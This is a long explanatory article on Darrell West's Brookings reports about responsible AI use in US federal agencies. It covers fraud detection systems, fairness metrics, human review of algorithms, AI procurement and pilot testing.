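# Darrell West on responsible use of AI in US federal agencies

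## Who is Darrell West, and why does he want federal agencies to use AI?

Darrell M. West is a political scientist who studies how governments use technology. He is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, D.C. Since 2021, he has written a series of reports on how US federal agencies should use artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for computer systems that do tasks that used to require human intelligence. West's first examples were systems that search large sets of financial records for signs of fraud.

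West earned a doctorate in political science at Indiana University in 1981 and later taught at Brown University, where he directed the Taubman Center for Public Policy from 2000 to 2008. His book *Digital Government* (2005) won an American Political Science Association award for the best book on technology, according to Brookings' profile, *Darrell M. West*. At Brookings he became vice president and director of Governance Studies, the program that covers political institutions. He still held that post in spring 2022, when he opened a Brookings (2022) webinar on responsible AI. He now works in the Center for Technology Innovation.

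Most of West's advice to agencies is in two reports. He published *Using AI and machine learning to reduce government fraud* on September 10, 2021, and *Six Steps to Responsible AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out a six-part program of safeguards, on March 30, 2022. Both predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. West's dated list of his own work, *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West*, runs to January 2026. Judging by their titles, three more entries bear on agencies' own use of technology: one on office automation (November 2021), one on federal procurement (April 2023) and one warning that AI can enable public surveillance (April 2025). Most of his other recent titles concern topics such as disinformation, elections and data centers.

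Both came out of Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, in a series called *AI Governance* that West led. Microsoft, which sells software to federal agencies, donates to the initiative. Brookings discloses this support at the end of the 2021 report and states that donations do not influence the findings. In a footnote, West thanks two people at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with a large federal business, for their observations on AI. None of this shows that anyone distorted a conclusion, but easier government purchasing, one of West's ten recommendations in 2021, would suit both companies.

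### The office that sets the rules

West addresses his advice to agencies, but they do not set their technology policies alone. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, tells them how to manage money, technology and AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported in *CMS Has Implemented a Predictive Analytics System* (2012) that OMB already required agencies to define performance measures for their computer systems and to check afterward whether the systems met their objectives. That was before the current interest in AI.

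An OMB memorandum is a numbered instruction to agencies. The most important ones for AI are M-24-10, from 2024, and M-25-21, from 2025. An AI use-case inventory is an agency's published list of its AI uses, some of which are exempt.

### The case West made in 2021

West's case for AI starts with the scale of federal spending, which he concluded officials could not track with traditional tools. The federal government planned to spend over $6 trillion in fiscal year 2022, and Congress had approved about $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief in 2020 and another $1.9 trillion in 2021. Much of that money went out quickly and under weak controls. The Small Business Administration relaxed its usual checks while running the Paycheck Protection Program, which had $670 billion for loans to businesses. Unemployment claims rose from 5.1 million in 2019 to over 42 million in 2020, and nearly every state handled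 them on computer systems that were decades old. The Treasury's inspector general for taxes estimated that 1.1 million stimulus payments, worth $1.4 billion, had gone to dead people by the end of April 2020.

Later figures support West on the size of the problem. The Labor Department admitted in 2023 that Pandemic Unemployment Assistance had an improper payment rate of 36 percent. In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, Weidinger (2026) thinks this rate still understates what taxpayers lost. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Fraud requires willful misrepresentation, so an improper payment caused by a clerical error counts toward the 36 percent but is not fraud.

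The traditional tools West had in mind were telephone hotlines, whistleblowers, spot inspections and audits. He cites a 2010 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips accounted for 46% of detected government fraud, internal audits for 15%, management reviews for 12% and software for less than 1%. West takes this as a sign of how little digital oversight existed. That is reasonable, but the report was eleven years old when he used it, and its title, *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse*, suggests a narrower subject than his. Occupational fraud is fraud that people commit against their employers. Coworkers are well placed to notice a clerk who steals from their agency, which is a different problem from a stranger who files a thousand false unemployment claims.

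West proposes that software search all the records for outliers and that human investigators then decide whether an outlier is fraud. He also wants agencies to catch bad payments before sending the money, since recovering it afterward takes a great deal of staff time.

He found agencies already working this way. The Internal Revenue Service spent $400 million on its Return Review Program, which assesses the fraud risk of tax returns that claim refunds. The Securities and Exchange Commission has systems that look for accounting fraud and insider trading, and another that sorts companies into high, medium and low risk. West gives few results for these systems, and Medicare is the example he supports with numbers.

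### How the Medicare Fraud Prevention System works

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare receives more than a billion claims a year from about 1.5 million doctors, hospitals and suppliers. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, generally has to pay each claim within 14 to 30 days of receiving it. For years it pursued fraud only after paying. In 2010 Congress set aside $100 million for a system to analyze claims before payment, and CMS launched that system, called the Fraud Prevention System, in July 2011.

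GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) describes the sequence:

1. Claims enter the system before payment. It compares each provider's billing pattern with models of fraudulent behavior. One model picks out providers who bill for far more services in a single day than their peers.
2. The system gives the providers it has picked out a risk score, which puts them in order of priority.
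3. Private contractors who investigate fraud for CMS review the leads and open formal investigations where the suspicion holds up. They interview patients and providers, visit premises and read through claims by hand.
4. Depending on what they find, CMS can hold a provider's payments, demand money back or end the provider's right to bill Medicare. Suspected crimes go to the health department's inspector general and possibly on to prosecutors.

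Some of the models apply fixed rules, some look for anomalies, some learn from known fraud cases, and some trace links between suspects, according to Health Data Management's *OIG*. The system can also refuse a claim automatically, but only when the claim breaks a specific Medicare rule, such as by misstating where a doctor treated the patient. It does not refuse claims based only on a risk score, and CMS officials told GAO that they had no legal authority to do so.

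West reports the agency's estimate that the system helped "prevent or identify nearly $1.5 billion" in improper and potentially fraudulent payments between 2011 and the end of 2015. The money "identified" includes payments that CMS asked providers to return, and providers do not return all of it. GAO says in a footnote that the actual savings were lower. For 2014, for example, CMS reported $454 million prevented or identified, but estimated actual savings of $133 million. If the ratio was similar in other years, which it may not have been, actual savings over the whole period were about $440 million. That would still exceed the roughly $90 million in contracts that CMS awarded in 2011 to build and run the system, though this figure leaves out the cost of investigators' time.

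West also reports that the Medicare system accounted for 25 percent of estimated savings from prepayment reviews, in which staff examine a provider's claims before paying them. That was $15.0 million of $59.8 million in fiscal 2015. The system contributed to 311 of the 546 reviews, but these seem to have been smaller cases, saving an average of about $48,000 each, compared with roughly $190,000 for the rest.

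GAO also found that the system's leads started about one in five investigations in fiscal years 2015 and 2016, while referrals started about half. Referrals include complaints from patients and providers, as well as leads from law enforcement and other contractors. The contractors still valued the system because its leads came with claims data and arrived soon enough after treatment for patients to remember what had happened. It did not speed up the investigations themselves. In fiscal 2016, 38 percent of the investigations it started ended in action against the provider, short of the agency's 45 percent goal.

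CMS was slow to measure the system's results. In 2012 GAO found that CMS had not quantified the system's benefits or reviewed whether it worked, and that CMS could not yet hold back a payment while someone checked the claim. CMS later adopted a performance measure in response. According to its audit summary, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) certified the reported savings but also found that CMS might be unable to trace them to individual models. Without that information, an agency knows roughly what the whole system is worth but has no good way to tell which models to drop.

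Independent auditors have at least examined the Medicare numbers. West supports his broader claim that such systems pay for themselves with a 2018 article in which the consulting firm McKinsey reports "returns on investment ranging from 10:1 to 15:1". McKinsey advises organizations on this kind of project and presents the figures as success stories, so they are a poor basis for predicting what an average agency would get.

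### The Dutch system that a court stopped

West acknowledges that such systems can go wrong. His main example is Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in welfare, allowances and taxes. He briefly quotes The Hague District Court's finding that the law behind it failed to strike a "fair balance" between privacy and the benefits of new technology. The full judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), poses more problems for his argument than his short account suggests.

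SyRI linked files from several public bodies. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and benefits records, and the judges found it hard to think of personal data that fell outside them. A risk model gave points for each warning sign and flagged anyone who scored above a threshold. Staff at a government inspectorate checked these cases for errors before issuing a "risk report", which marked a person as worth investigating. The government could keep that report for up to two years and had no duty to tell the person.

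The court agreed with the government that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and it did not object to risk profiles as such. It also assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. But it objected to the secrecy. The government refused to disclose the warning signs or the model, even to the judges, arguing that people would change their behavior to avoid detection. As a result, nobody outside the government could check whether the model worked, or whether it singled out people for being poor or having an immigrant background. Singling people out was a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court ruled that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of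 the groups that brought the case.

SyRI had the same basic design that West recommends, in which software flags cases and a person checks them. The judges found the human check insufficient because the way staff made the final selection was as secret as the model. Referral to a human investigator is therefore not much of a safeguard by itself. The ruling does not bind American agencies, and Medicare's system mostly scores businesses that bill the government, whereas SyRI scored people who might depend on a benefit to pay the rent. The comparison is strongest when an agency uses these tools on individual claimants.

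West is less careful about a British example. He cites the welfare department's use of algorithms to judge whether benefit claims are true and does not criticize it, though his source is a 2019 *Guardian* article headlined "Benefits System Automation Could Plunge Claimants Deeper Into Poverty".

Beth Simone Noveck, then New Jersey's chief innovation officer, raised a related doubt at the report's launch, a Brookings webinar that West hosted called *How Technology Can Reduce Government Fraud* (2021). She praised the report and approved of using AI to audit government contracts, as Brazil's audit court does. But she warned that spending too much on catching fraud among people who apply for food stamps or unemployment pay could be a bad use of money that might instead improve the services they need.

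### Federal evidence since then

The losses have continued. GAO estimates that fraud costs the federal government $233 billion to $521 billion a year. It calculated that range from 2018–2022 data and repeated it in September 2026 in *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government*. Agencies reported at least $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025, $24 billion more than the year before, according to The Washington Times (2026).

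There is less evidence that AI in particular is the remedy. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that AI has the "potential" to help. But in one of the largest successes described in his testimony, *Data Quality and a Skilled Workforce Are Essential* (2026), the Small Business Administration followed GAO's recommendation and screened its early Paycheck Protection loans with a tool that checked them against fixed rules, "not using AI". It found $4.7 billion that had gone to ineligible recipients or unauthorized purposes. West had used the same loan program to show why agencies needed better technology. He was right that they needed software, although finding this money did not require AI.

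The Treasury also checks for payments to the dead. Its Do Not Pay service compares payments with lists of ineligible people and firms. After the service gained temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full death records, the Treasury put the net benefit at $109 million in the first year. Thomas counts the service among the tools that work without AI, although GovCIO Media covers it in an article titled *AI-Based Tools Help Treasury Fight Fraud, GAO Report Says*. The obstacle was getting legal access to another agency's data, and West had named restrictions on data sharing as a barrier in 2021. 660 AM The Answer's *$186 billion in federal payment errors likely an undercount* reports that President Trump signed a law on payments to deceased people in February 2026.

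The strongest newer reason for agencies to adopt AI may be that criminals have it too. Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer in the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office, said in September 2026 that criminals are turning to AI to commit fraud just as the government is turning to it to fight fraud (Graham, 2026, *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). Fixed rules that worked on the loans of 2020 may do worse against forged documents and invented identities that improve every year. Agencies still need to meet Thomas's conditions of good data, staff who understand the tool and a person who oversees it. He warned that the government will lose public trust if a tool makes errors.

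## What safeguards does West want, and would they work?

West's 2022 report for Brookings starts from a practical problem. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should be fair, transparent, private and safe, but agencies often do not know how to act on those principles or what to do when they conflict. He proposes six steps:

1. Write concrete codes of conduct.
2. Give employees operational tools that promote ethical principles and fight bias.
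3. Set clear benchmarks and metrics for evaluating systems.
4. Rely on technical standards for common problems.
5. Experiment through pilot projects and sandboxes, which are protected settings where staff can try out AI at low risk to the public.
6. Build a workforce with both technical and nontechnical skills.

The steps overlap. West puts human oversight under operational tools, for example, and discusses outside reviewers under both benchmarks and pilots.

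### Codes of conduct and a ban on surveillance

West wants every agency's code to require that algorithms be unbiased, transparent and safe, and that they keep personal records confidential. Each agency would add rules for its own mission. Health and education agencies need to be especially careful with records. Defense agencies have to decide which uses of facial recognition and autonomous weapons are acceptable. West thinks countries can negotiate limits even in defense, as they did for chemical and biological weapons.

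West also thinks a code will not help much unless it defines which software it covers, but he offers no definition. Meg Young, a Cornell Tech researcher who had studied local surveillance laws, said at *Operationalizing Responsible AI*, a Brookings webinar West hosted in April 2022, that a narrow definition misses harmful technologies, while a wide one could put cell phones and Microsoft Excel through an AI review. For example, a code limited to advanced machine learning might have missed SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system. It would be safer to define coverage by what a system can do to people, such as start an investigation or delay a benefit.

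By April 2025, West wanted more than codes, and in Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) he called for a ban on agencies using AI or facial recognition to spy on individuals or monitor their public statements on social media. He was worried about the people in charge as well as the technology, writing that "Trump loyalists" now ran the major agencies and that the administration was going after its critics.

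The evidence West cites varies in strength. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it was using digital tools to search the social media posts of visa and green card applicants for signs of "extremist" rhetoric or "antisemitic activity". His other main example, the Environmental Protection Agency, comes from a Reuters report. Sources told Reuters that Trump appointees had informed some of the agency's managers that Elon Musk's team was introducing AI to monitor workers, including for language hostile to Trump or Musk. West notes that the agency called the report "categorically false".

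Musk's team was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative the Trump administration began in January 2025. West discussed its use of AI with Allison Stanger, a professor at Middlebury College, on *TechTank*, a podcast he co-hosts. According to the episode summary on Lawfare, DOGE staff gained extraordinary access to government databases, downloaded some of their contents to unauthorized file servers and led efforts to merge agencies' data.

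A conduct code would do little about these practices if an agency's leaders approved of them, since the leaders would also enforce the code. A ban passed by Congress would be harder to ignore, but West does not say who should impose his ban or what counts as spying. As worded, the ban might stop a fraud investigator from using AI to check a suspect's public posts, and it is unclear whether West intends that.

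### Sharing data between agencies

In his 2021 fraud report for Brookings, West complained that federal privacy rules, among other obstacles, prevented departments from combining their data and so delayed anti-fraud systems. Musk later made a similar argument, and President Trump ordered agencies to break down "information silos", partly to detect overpayments and fraud. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025), a commentary that West did not write, warns that breaking down these silos could produce a central database of tax returns, health records and Social Security numbers.

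The main law involved, the Privacy Act of 1974, bars an agency from disclosing a person's records without written consent unless one of 12 exceptions applies. One exception covers any "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies define their own routine uses and announce them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the Brookings commentary, the government could arguably build the central database lawfully by publishing the right notices. The act therefore restricts agencies less than West suggested in 2021, and too little to provide the protection his 2025 warning calls for.

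His two positions are consistent only if agencies share no more than a specific check requires. The Treasury needs to know whether someone due a payment has died, but it doesn't need that person's medical file. Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described a workable practice in a dissent on DOGE's access to Social Security records, writing that similar fraud investigations typically start with high-level, anonymized data. West sets no such limit in either text. Without one, an official who can search linked records for false claimants could also search them for critics.

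Extra checks do not always find much fraud, either. When DOGE introduced new checks for certain claims made to the Social Security Administration by telephone, they flagged only two of 110,000 claims as very likely to be fraudulent and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%.

### Benchmarks for fairness

West wants agencies to measure both whether outcomes are equitable and whether the process, including the facts a system uses, is fair. He cites survey research by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who found that a fair process "may be achieved with little cost to outcome fairness".

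Leaving out an objectionable fact, such as a loan applicant's race, is not enough, because other facts can stand in for it. A lender's software may still use a proxy, such as a home address in a segregated city. West wants experts to agree on technical standards that guard against proxies, but he does not describe any. Testing for proxies is also difficult because the tester needs to know the race or sex of the people affected, which an agency may not have recorded.

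In 2021, West suggested that software designers could borrow numerical guidelines like the "four-fifths rule" for hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, uses this rule. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply, it should hire at least 40% of the women. A large disparity would lead to further analysis but would not by itself prove bias.

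The rule's legal standing is now shaky. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC issued in 1978 and now plans to rescind, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. The guidelines concern disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. In June 2026, *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (Hill, 2026) reported on a Justice Department opinion against disparate-impact protection. The EEOC then projected a final rule for November, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In October, the proposed rescission went to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), and a case on disparate-impact liability was headed to the Supreme Court (Law360's *Employment Authority*).

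The Civil Rights Act would remain in force if the guidelines were withdrawn. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI hiring tools. An agency could also keep using the four-fifths calculation as an internal warning sign, but it would still have to decide whether a test made for hiring suits fraud detection.

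### Why fairness measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, two groups each submit 1,000 benefit claims, and fraud is twice as common in group B as in group A. In both groups, the system catches 80% of the fraudulent claims, and half of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 900 | 800 |
| Claims the system flags | 160 | 320 |
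| Frauds among the flags | 80 | 160 |
| Honest claims among the flags | 80 | 160 |
| Share of all claims not flagged | 84% | 68% |
| Share of honest claims wrongly flagged | 8.9% | 20% |

The system passes the four-fifths test, since 68% divided by 84% is 0.81. It catches fraud equally well in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But an honest claimant in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the other group.

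The gap follows from the arithmetic:

share of honest claims wrongly flagged = share of frauds caught × wrong flags per right flag × frauds per honest claim

For group A that is 0.8 × 1 × 1/9, or 8.9%, and for group B it is 0.8 × 1 × 1/4, or 20%. Only the last number differs. As long as the groups have different fraud rates and the system wrongly flags some claims, it cannot catch the same share of fraud in both groups, give equally reliable flags and flag the same share of honest claimants, all at the same time. The agency could flag fewer claims in group B, which would spare some honest people but let more fraud through.

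The four-fifths result also depends on what the agency counts. In hiring, the rule compares how often people in each group get something they want. If the agency instead compared how often it flags each group, 16% and 32%, the ratio would be 0.5 and the system would fail. A real agency also doesn't know the true fraud rates, only what investigators found where they looked.

West quotes Richard Berk and colleagues, who studied risk assessment in criminal justice, on why it is "impossible simultaneously to satisfy all kinds of fairness", and he thinks they are probably right. But he gives no rule for choosing between kinds of fairness. He recommends error analysis, including checks for bias, which could reveal the gap between 8.9% and 20% but not whether it is acceptable.

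At the 2022 webinar, Young counted about 20 definitions of fairness and suggested asking the people affected which one best suits the system. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, then a researcher at Princeton, added that when principles conflict and the possible harm is serious, not using the system has to be an option. It makes sense to choose a definition according to the stakes. If a flag by itself delays someone's rent money, the share of honest people flagged should probably count most. If it leads only to a quick look at the records, an agency has a better case for tolerating some difference between groups.

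### Can people catch the system's mistakes?

West wants people to stay involved in "some types" of AI decisions, though he does not say which. He cites two works with opposite implications.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is the more hopeful one. It examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case if the score for the risk that the child would end up in care outside the home was 18 or higher. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs and display some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done.

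Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the software had understated, compared with around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, as more than half of the investigations into understated cases led the county to offer services, compared with 15% for the other cases in that range.

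They were less good at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the software flagged as needing approval to drop, and still investigated 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. This is the more important finding for fraud detection, because a score that is too high can put an honest claimant under investigation.

Conditions in Allegheny County were also favorable. Staff could look up the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Research that Watkins described on another child-welfare system gives some reason for doubt, because less experienced caseworkers were far more likely to accept the system's output than those with about eight years or more in the job. The Allegheny study also mainly tested whether staff could make up for faulty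 inputs. Bias in a model may be harder to spot when the inputs are correct.

In the other work, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also concluded that the requirement creates a false sense of security and helps vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

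West reports Green's doubts and calls for people to get better at overcoming their biases, but he does not resolve the disagreement. He also leaves out Green's remedy, which is to make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. West cited an unpublished draft that Green revised twice after West's report came out, so the version West read may not have included this proposal. West's footnotes list a partial answer to Green, a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI system's advice, but he does not discuss it.

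Newer research suggests that how well review works depends a lot on who does it and how hard it is. Nine of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way. This counts against Green's more sweeping conclusion.

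Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public, but they did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

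Even a careful reviewer needs reliable information to check against. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure of Avola, a program that helps Dutch caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. If a government database holds outdated information about an applicant, the caseworker has to notice, and one who trusts the software to be objective may not. Allegheny's staff had an advantage because they could open records that still held the correct history.

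Some agencies may not have enough reviewers. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Rojas was discussing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for computer networks and security. He wanted them to have minimal privileges under continuous monitoring, and he was not proposing that they decide benefit claims. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favor of human oversight at the same event.

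A person with too many cases can also be a reviewer in name only. Green made this point about Google's automated bans of Gmail accounts, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends random audits of reviewers' decisions and records of how often each official overrules the system, which can show an agency whether it has this problem. An official who never overrules the system, or who approves cases too fast to have read them, is not providing oversight. West wants agencies to track how their algorithms perform, and they could easily extend that tracking to the people who check the algorithms.

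### Audits and transparency

West wants outsiders to check these systems as well. His 2022 report recommends open-source software, data sharing and open application programming interfaces (connections that let one program request data from another). Outside organizations could then assess how a system performs. He also endorses a proposal by Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute to let researchers and auditors examine systems already in use.

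West does not work through the problems that this much openness would create. Giving outsiders the data behind a benefits system could expose the private records he wants to protect, and publishing a fraud model's code could help people evade it, as the Dutch government argued about SyRI. A better arrangement is to let independent auditors see the model and data in confidence. At the webinar, Young described a similar arrangement in which a university acted as a trusted third party so that researchers could study companies' proprietary data without making it public.

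In his 2021 report, West proposes review boards inside agencies, modeled on the university committees that approve research on human subjects. Ethicists and other experts would look for problems before an agency used an AI system. University committees can refuse to approve a study, but West does not say whether his boards could stop an AI project. Without that power, agencies could easily ignore their advice.

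At the webinar, Watkins distinguished audits from impact assessments. An audit checks whether a system does what it is supposed to do, while an impact assessment looks at whom it may affect and how. Social scientists can interview those people to find harms an audit would miss. She traced impact assessments to environmental law, where residents could take an assessment to court and show that actual pollution exceeded the level it specified. West said he liked both tools, but his report does not propose any comparable way for people affected by an AI system to enforce the findings. Watkins also warned that privacy assessments had often turned into checklists that companies filled in just before or even after launching a product.

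West's report uses Seattle's surveillance law as an example of procedural safeguards, but Young said the city's assessments sometimes ran to hundreds of pages for a single technology, too long for advocates to use. She preferred a short list based on work by Upturn, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C.: the system's existence, its purpose, the policies governing its use, and its inputs and outputs. She would add the name and contact details of someone who can handle questions and complaints. She thought most agencies could publish this within weeks, and a fraud unit could do so without revealing the score at which it starts an investigation.

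## How should agencies buy, test and staff AI?

In a 2021 Brookings report, West blamed agencies' slow progress with AI largely on how they work. He wrote that buying technology took too long and that many buyers could not judge an algorithm. Managers feared failure and preferred the status quo. Departments learned little from one another, so each was "reinventing the wheel". His remedies for purchasing, testing and staffing depend on one another, because an agency that cannot judge a product will struggle to write a good contract for it or run a useful trial.

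### Buying AI

According to West, a federal agency making a purchase first works out what job it needs done and compares ways of doing it. It then asks companies for proposals and formally analyzes the bids. Losing bidders can appeal if they object to how the agency ran the competition. West says even large firms with long federal experience find the process hard to speed up, and newcomers may not know which forms, clearances and certifications they need.

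West wants a faster process but does not say which steps to shorten. Agencies scrutinize a purchase during some of the slow steps. An agency that skips the comparison of alternatives, for instance, may never ask whether simple fixed rules would work as well as AI. GAO found that vendors sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not taken the first step of setting specific requirements for it. Skipping that step may save time, but it leaves the agency with little to test the product against.

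In his 2022 Brookings report, West writes that a commercial product may be good enough for a fairly straightforward task that resembles something private companies do, but that an agency may need custom software when the mission or the design is complicated.

West does not say who should write the custom software. A 2020 study he cites found that agencies' own staff had developed about half of federal AI applications, but that a number of these were not fully in use. Direct File, the Internal Revenue Service's free online tax-filing tool, is a more encouraging example of in-house software, though it is not an AI tool. At *The Future of Public Service*, a Brookings forum West moderated in May 2025, Don Moynihan of the University of Michigan said that the government had built Direct File for less than a traditional vendor would have charged, and that DOGE then ended the project and broke up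 the team.

West also recommends AI templates, ready-made packages that an agency can adapt without employing many programmers. He wants ethicists, social scientists and lawyers to help design them, and he writes that there "cannot be questions" about how the templates reach decisions. That is a very high standard, given that he says in the same report that AI is an "indecipherable black box" for most people.

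Templates could save a lot of repeated work but could also spread one mistake across many agencies. Qian Yang, a Cornell University computer scientist, raised both possibilities at the April 2022 Brookings webinar. She said more and more AI products were being built on the same few models, so making those models reliable could bring faster progress than checking every product separately. But she thought this dependence on shared technology raised serious security concerns.

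### Contract terms that could save time

West wants agencies to buy AI faster and examine it more closely. Meg Young's answer at the webinar suggests a way to do both. She called procurement "an amazing lever" because an agency can compel a vendor to supply evaluations, documentation and extra features during negotiations, but often has little insight into the vendor's work after buying the product. Young would also use the negotiations to tell the vendor which definition of fairness the people affected had chosen.

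She expected such demands to eventually become a routine part of purchasing, as cybersecurity checks are, and thought standard contract terms could work across many sectors. These would save each agency the time of writing its own.

A good standard contract would require the vendor to report error rates on the agency's own cases and give independent auditors confidential access. It would also let the agency start with a small trial and pay for wider use only if the trial met agreed targets. Officials told GAO that they buy AI as a service, with the vendor supplying the system's output on an ongoing basis. The vendor could therefore replace the model after the agency had tested it, so the contract also has to require notice and a new test when the model changes.

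The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has drafted a clause on government data rights and safeguards for AI. GSA did not list the clause in an advance notice of the contract changes planned for June 2026, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

An agency can demand more when several companies want the contract, because a company without competitors has less reason to accept an audit. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found that agencies had awarded a significant number of AI contracts without competition, probably because officials believed only one company could do the work.

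Vendors can also impose conditions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary labeled the company a supply chain risk, which, according to Denford and colleagues, effectively ended its work for the whole federal government. West had called for a ban on government surveillance with AI a year earlier. The dispute suggests that contracts are a weak way to limit how the government uses AI, since it can punish a vendor that insists on a limit.

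### What agencies have bought

Denford and colleagues examined 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, compared with $675 million under the previous batch. The newer batch covers about 30 months and the older one about 20, so monthly commitments grew roughly sevenfold. Federal purchasing may still be as cumbersome as West said, but even so, commitments have grown very fast.

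Most of that growth is in defense. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that. All other agencies, including the benefit and tax agencies that are the main subject of West's fraud report, account for about $1.1 billion. The true civilian total could be higher, because a search for "AI" in contract descriptions can miss ordinary software with AI built in.

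West also wanted firms owned by women and minorities to have a fair chance at federal contracts, since some lacked experience with the process or faced structural barriers. About 34% of the AI contracts were set aside for small businesses, but Denford and colleagues found only two in the categories for women-owned small businesses. They give no figure for minority-owned firms. Women-owned firms probably won more than two contracts, because those categories might not include firms that won open competitions. The researchers could not tell whether the low number was due to President Trump's order reversing diversity initiatives or to barriers that already existed. Simpler paperwork might help new firms, but the growth in spending has not been enough to create the fair chance West wanted.

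### From review to full use

West's two reports together describe four stages of testing, although he does not separate sandboxes sharply from pilots:

1. **Review.** Before a pilot, the agency discloses its plans, takes public comments and allows challenges over due process, meaning people's right to fair treatment. It also checks whether the system might put some groups at a disadvantage.
2. **Sandbox.** Staff try the system in a protected setting, look for defects and refine the design.
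3. **Pilot.** The agency uses the system on a small scale and measures how well it works and how it affects people, including legally protected groups.
4. **Wider use.** If the pilot succeeds, the agency extends the system. Researchers and auditors can keep examining it, and officials share what they learned with other agencies.

West cites Reisman and colleagues when he says agencies "typically" go through the reviews in the first stage. But their paper proposed a framework for agencies to adopt, so it doesn't show that agencies already do these reviews.

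The pilot matters because a product may be less accurate in an agency than its vendor reports. Young said at the webinar that vendors' accuracy figures often come from laboratory tests that do not resemble the places where people use the products. She also warned that a system that works in one setting may not suit another. A successful pilot in one office is therefore weak evidence that the system will work in a different program.

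Yang suggested starting with something simpler than the intended product. A team that wants AI to detect cancer in medical images, for example, could first give doctors a basic system with fixed rules and see how they and their patients react. She also favored measuring how well a doctor performs with the AI, rather than the AI alone. A federal agency could do the same with fraud investigators.

West sets no threshold for moving from a pilot to full use. He says only that agencies can scale up when "preliminary tests go well", so an agency could judge its results too optimistically. Suppose a pilot handles 1,000 claims and makes no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 3 in 1,000. So the agency could not confidently rule out 3,000 serious errors in a million claims.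 To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, it would need about 30,000 claims without a serious error.

An agency should decide before the pilot what error rate it can accept, and make the pilot large enough to show whether the system exceeds it. If it waits until afterward, managers who want the project to succeed will be tempted to accept whatever result they get.

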